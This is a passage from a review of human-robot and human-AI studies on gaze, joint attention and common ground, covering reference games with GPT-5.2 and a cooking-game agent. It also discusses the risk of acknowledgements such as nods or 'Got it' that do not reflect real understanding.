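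The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small and Breazeal and colleagues report no significance tests on times or errors. The shrugs may also account for part of the benefit. Participants found the more expressive robot easier to understand, but they did not rate the interaction as more effective.

Huang and Thomaz (2011) isolated the effect of gaze more cleanly in *Effects of Responding to, Initiating and Ensuring Joint Attention in Human-Robot Interaction*. Twenty people taught a robot called Simon the colours of three objects and then their names, such as "banana" for the yellow one. Simon looked at the object being pointed at or talked about with half of the people, and kept looking at the person with the other half. In both groups, its ears blinked when it heard speech. Huang and Thomaz counted errors and wasted steps instead of measuring time.

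| Average per person | Simon looked at the objects | Simon looked only at the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors while teaching** | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| **Steps to recover from errors** | 4.0 | 22.6 |
| **Unnecessary repeated labels** | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| **Requests for confirmation** | 4.5 | 9.8 |

Huang and Thomaz report all four differences as highly significant. Their means and standard deviations support a significant difference in errors and confirmations, but not in repeated labels. The figure of 4.0 steps comes from only two people, because nobody else in that group had an error to recover from. People also rated the responsive robot higher on all seven questions, including how intelligent it seemed.

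In both experiments, a glance at the right object gave people what Clark and Brennan call positive evidence of understanding, because it showed that the robot had registered their gesture. The robot did not need to represent that it and the person were attending together. A lamp that lit up beside the recognised object might have worked as well. Huang and Thomaz similarly ask whether Simon could have responded by flashing its ears, but they did not test this.

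They also studied "ensuring" joint attention, in which whoever directs attention checks that the other is attending and tries again if not. Fifteen people watched videos of Simon. In one scene, a visitor walks away from Simon's presentation to take a phone call. In one version, Simon waits and later glances at the visitor from time to time. In the other, Simon carries on presenting. Fourteen people preferred the first version. Viewers also tended to judge that the visitor would remember more in that version, but the study didn't test any visitor's memory.

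### How people interpret a robot's gaze

People may read intentions into a robot's gaze even when the robot cannot respond to them. In *Investigating joint attention mechanisms through spoken human–robot interaction*, Staudte and Crocker (2011) showed people videos of a robot whose only moving part was a camera on a swivelling mount. The robot compared objects on a table, including a small pink pyramid and a tall brown one, in sentences such as "The cylinder is taller than the pyramid that is pink." A second before the word "pyramid", the camera either pointed at the pyramid the robot was about to mention, pointed at the other one, or gave no clue.

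Forty-eight people judged whether such sentences were true. They answered about 150 milliseconds faster when the camera pointed at the right pyramid than when it gave no clue. A misleading camera seemed to slow them down, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Another 36 people corrected the robot's mistakes aloud. If it said that the cylinder was taller than the brown pyramid, they could change "taller" to "shorter" or "brown" to "pink". They chose the pink pyramid more often when the camera had pointed at it. Some also "corrected" true sentences. They did so in 21 trials when the camera had pointed at the wrong pyramid, trusting its direction over the robot's words, compared with four when it had pointed at the right one and one when it had given no clue.

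Not every robot's gaze has such a strong effect. Admoni, Bank and colleagues (2011), in *Robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention*, found that photographed faces, drawn faces and arrows shifted people's attention automatically, but the gaze of two robots did not. This finding is compatible with the stronger effect if people follow a robot's gaze mainly when they expect it to be informative, as it may be when the robot is speaking. *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes* (2026) cites evidence that a robot's gaze shifts attention only after eye contact, and that joint attention is stronger when people believe the robot can see the object. Both findings fit Laing's view that eye contact makes later looks part of something shared.

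Whether gaze improves performance depends on the task. Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016) found in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* that a robot's nonverbal cues made little difference when a task was easy. When people had more steps to remember or were interrupted, the cues improved their recall and speed.

Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Mozos (2021), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot*, found that a robot's head movements helped people in a simple task. Online, 276 people clicked on sandwich ingredients as a video of the robot Pepper named them. When Pepper turned its head towards each ingredient, they finished two sandwiches in 56.3 seconds on average, compared with 61.5 when it faced the camera. Participants also rated Pepper as warmer and more competent when it turned its head. But the 116 people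 who noticed no difference between the two versions were no faster with the head movements. They may have looked at the ingredients and ignored the robot. Morillo-Mendez and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which gaze cues slowed people down, and another in which a robot's head movements reduced errors without saving time.

People also learn how far to trust a robot. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026) had 49 people sort blue and yellow cubes opposite the humanoid robot iCub. Two bars on a screen showed which side was correct, and on hard trials their colours were almost equally mixed. Before each choice, iCub looked left or right. It looked the correct way 80 percent of the time for one group and half the time for the other.

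On hard trials, people made fewer errors when the robot looked the correct way than when it looked the wrong way, but only with the reliable robot. Sensible people would treat advice from any source this way. An arrow that was right 80 percent of the time might have helped just as much, so the benefit is not evidence that people shared attention with iCub.

### Matching baskets with a person or a model

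Gaze can show what a partner is attending to now, but common ground also lasts from one encounter to the next. Psychologists often study this by having pairs match the same pictures repeatedly, a method that Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs used in 1986. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare pairs of people with pairs that include a model that processes text and images.

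One partner, the director, sees 12 baskets in order and describes them by text message. The other, the matcher, sees the same baskets mixed with several extras and has to put the right 12 in the same order. They do this four times, with a new order each time. The baskets have no obvious names, so the partners have to invent some.

Two people usually begin with long descriptions and questions. Once the matcher accepts a description, the director can use a shorter version of it in the next round. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". Another director referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time", which an outsider couldn't have matched to a basket. Partners use fewer words and turns in later rounds because they don't have to describe a basket again once they have an accepted name for it.

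In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark found that people who overheard this kind of conversation identified the pictures less accurately than the matchers taking part in it. Practice with the pictures could also make people faster, but the matchers apparently had a further advantage because they could ask questions and help settle the names.

Zeng and colleagues tested 32 pairs of people and 39 pairs of a person and GPT-5.2. They turned off the model's extended reasoning so that it would reply quickly.

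| Director and matcher | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person and person** | 80% | +4.0 points | Shortest, and fell each round |
| **Model and person** | 85% | −15.3 points | About twice as many words at first, with no significant fall |
| **Person and model** | Lowest of the three | −1.1 points (not significant) | Most words and turns |

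When the model was the director, people did slightly better with its early descriptions than they did with a human director. But a fall of 15 points per round would leave accuracy at about 40 percent by round four. The model also kept adding new details to its descriptions instead of reusing those that had worked. Pairs of models became less accurate too, though more slowly, so the human partners were not the only cause of the decline.

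When a model was the matcher, people did much of the adapting. In one conversation, a person described a rabbit-shaped basket and the model asked whether it had little feet. The person then included the feet in later descriptions. By the fourth round, "the front facing rabbit with feet" was enough to identify the basket, but the model mentioned the rabbit's red eyes again in its confirmation.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of being able to build common ground. The long descriptions and the failure to reuse names are good evidence of a problem with grounding. The fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the model sometimes described the wrong basket. One matcher asked enough questions to place a difficult basket correctly in the first two rounds. In the third round, the model described a cat-shaped basket instead, and an agreed name could not have prevented that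 error. To separate the two problems, researchers could give the model a list of the agreed names with the correct picture for each.

The result may also depend on the model's settings. In a few games between two models with reasoning turned on, fourth-round accuracy was 92 to 100 percent, but the conversations remained long. Training can also shorten messages. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Yilun Hua and others that cut message length by up to 26 percent in a reference game.

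People rated human partners higher than the model for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability. On scales from 1 to 5, average ratings ranged from 4.25 to 4.88 for human partners and from 2.12 to 3.18 for the model. The lowest average, 2.12, came from people whose director was the model, when they rated whether collaboration had improved over time. In this experiment, the ratings were consistent with performance.

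### A cooking partner that models the person

A machine can also make people feel understood without improving the team's performance. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this using a simulated kitchen modelled on the video game Overcooked. A person and an agent based on GPT-4o mini prepared burgers to order, and each could see everything the other did. They had to keep the narrow path around the counter clear and avoid making the same item twice.

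Everyone played three games with each of two versions of the agent. In one version, a theory-of-mind module regularly generated a short description of how the person played and how the agent should adjust. A description might be that the person worked on the most urgent orders first and that the agent should do the same. The other version lacked this module. The researchers also assigned each participant to one of four arrangements, which differed in who could send messages. They analysed data from 68 people.

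| Average of each person's best score | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody could send messages** | 177.2 | 180.8 |
| **Only the person could** | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| **Only the agent could** | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| **Both could** | 163.8 | 165.0 |

The module made no significant difference to team scores. But people agreed more strongly with "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the version that had it, even though nobody had told them how the versions differed. The effect was fairly small. People judged the agent mainly by its actions, such as whether it avoided repeating their work.

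Modelling a partner could still be useful despite the unchanged scores. The basic agent already handled urgent orders and could react to what it saw, so the module may have had little to add. It is also unclear whether the module helped with artificial partners. In a preliminary test with a simple program as the partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but scores varied so much across the ten games played with each version that the difference could be due to chance.

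Teams in the cooking game scored highest when nobody could send messages and lowest when both partners could. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and participants said that messages distracted them from cooking. When partners can watch each other work, a message is worth the interruption only if it conveys something they cannot see.

In later tests, by contrast, people did better with PIP and the Imagined We hunters than with the agents they were compared with, and had a better experience. PIP's partners were sometimes out of sight, so modelling partners could help PIP more than it could help the burger agent.

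### Displaying attention without tracking it

A look, a nod or the word "we" from a machine can suggest to people that it shares something with them. *Effects of Contingent Robot Response to the Situatedness of Human-Robot Interactions* (Jensen, 2018) describes displays of awareness as crucial to building common ground between people and robots. But a machine can produce such a display without tracking what the person is attending to or what the two have established, so the person may rely on common ground that does not exist.

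Suppose a robot registers 80 percent of the names people teach it. If it nods only when it has registered a name, a person can rely on the nod. If it nods every time, the probability that it has registered the name is still 80 percent after a nod, but a person who trusts the nod will stop checking. If that person teaches it three names, the robot will know all three only about 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

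In one session, the robot Leonardo nodded by accident after a person had named a button, although it had not learned the name. The person took the nod as an acknowledgement and needed longer than usual to discover the problem. Leonardo's other cues were useful because they depended on what its cameras and microphones had registered.

Language models can produce empty acknowledgements more fluently. In the fourth round of the conversation about the difficult basket, GPT-5.2 described a basket that the matcher had already placed, and the matcher pointed this out. The model replied "Got it" and then identified the same basket as correct for the current position, which caused another error. The reply sounded like a repair, but the model never went back to find the basket it should have described.

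The word "we" can be just as uninformative. The burger agent's instructions told it to call the team "us" and gave "We need a Bread" as an example message, so it would have used such words whether or not its theory-of-mind module was running. The words probably did little harm in that experiment, because people paid more attention to what the agent did than to what it said.

Tracking a user's attention can also help when the robot shows little sign of doing so. *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration* describes an earlier experiment in which a robot that followed the user's gaze sped up a sorting task and needed fewer clarifications. The robot could use gaze as information about what the user meant, whether or not the user felt that they were attending together.

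People soon notice that a partner is unreliable if they can see the results. Those who worked with the unreliable iCub got feedback after every choice and gained nothing from following its gaze. Those who matched baskets with GPT-5.2 gave it low ratings, and some human matchers soon stopped asking it questions. Stopping saved them wasted effort, but it also removed their best chance of correcting the model's mistakes.

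False displays are more dangerous when people discover mistakes late, as when Leonardo missed a name it would need only in the second half of the task. *The Robot in the Room* (2023) cites evidence that people attribute more engagement and more human-like traits to a robot that makes eye contact, so people may be slower to suspect a mistake when a robot is lifelike.

The iCub experiment varied whether the robot's gaze indicated the correct answer. Testing the risk of false common ground would require varying whether the gaze responded to the person. One robot could look and nod in response to its partner, while another replayed the looks and nods from someone else's session. If people checked the second robot's understanding no more often than the first's, and so left more of its errors uncorrected, its looks and nods would have misled them about what they shared with the robot.
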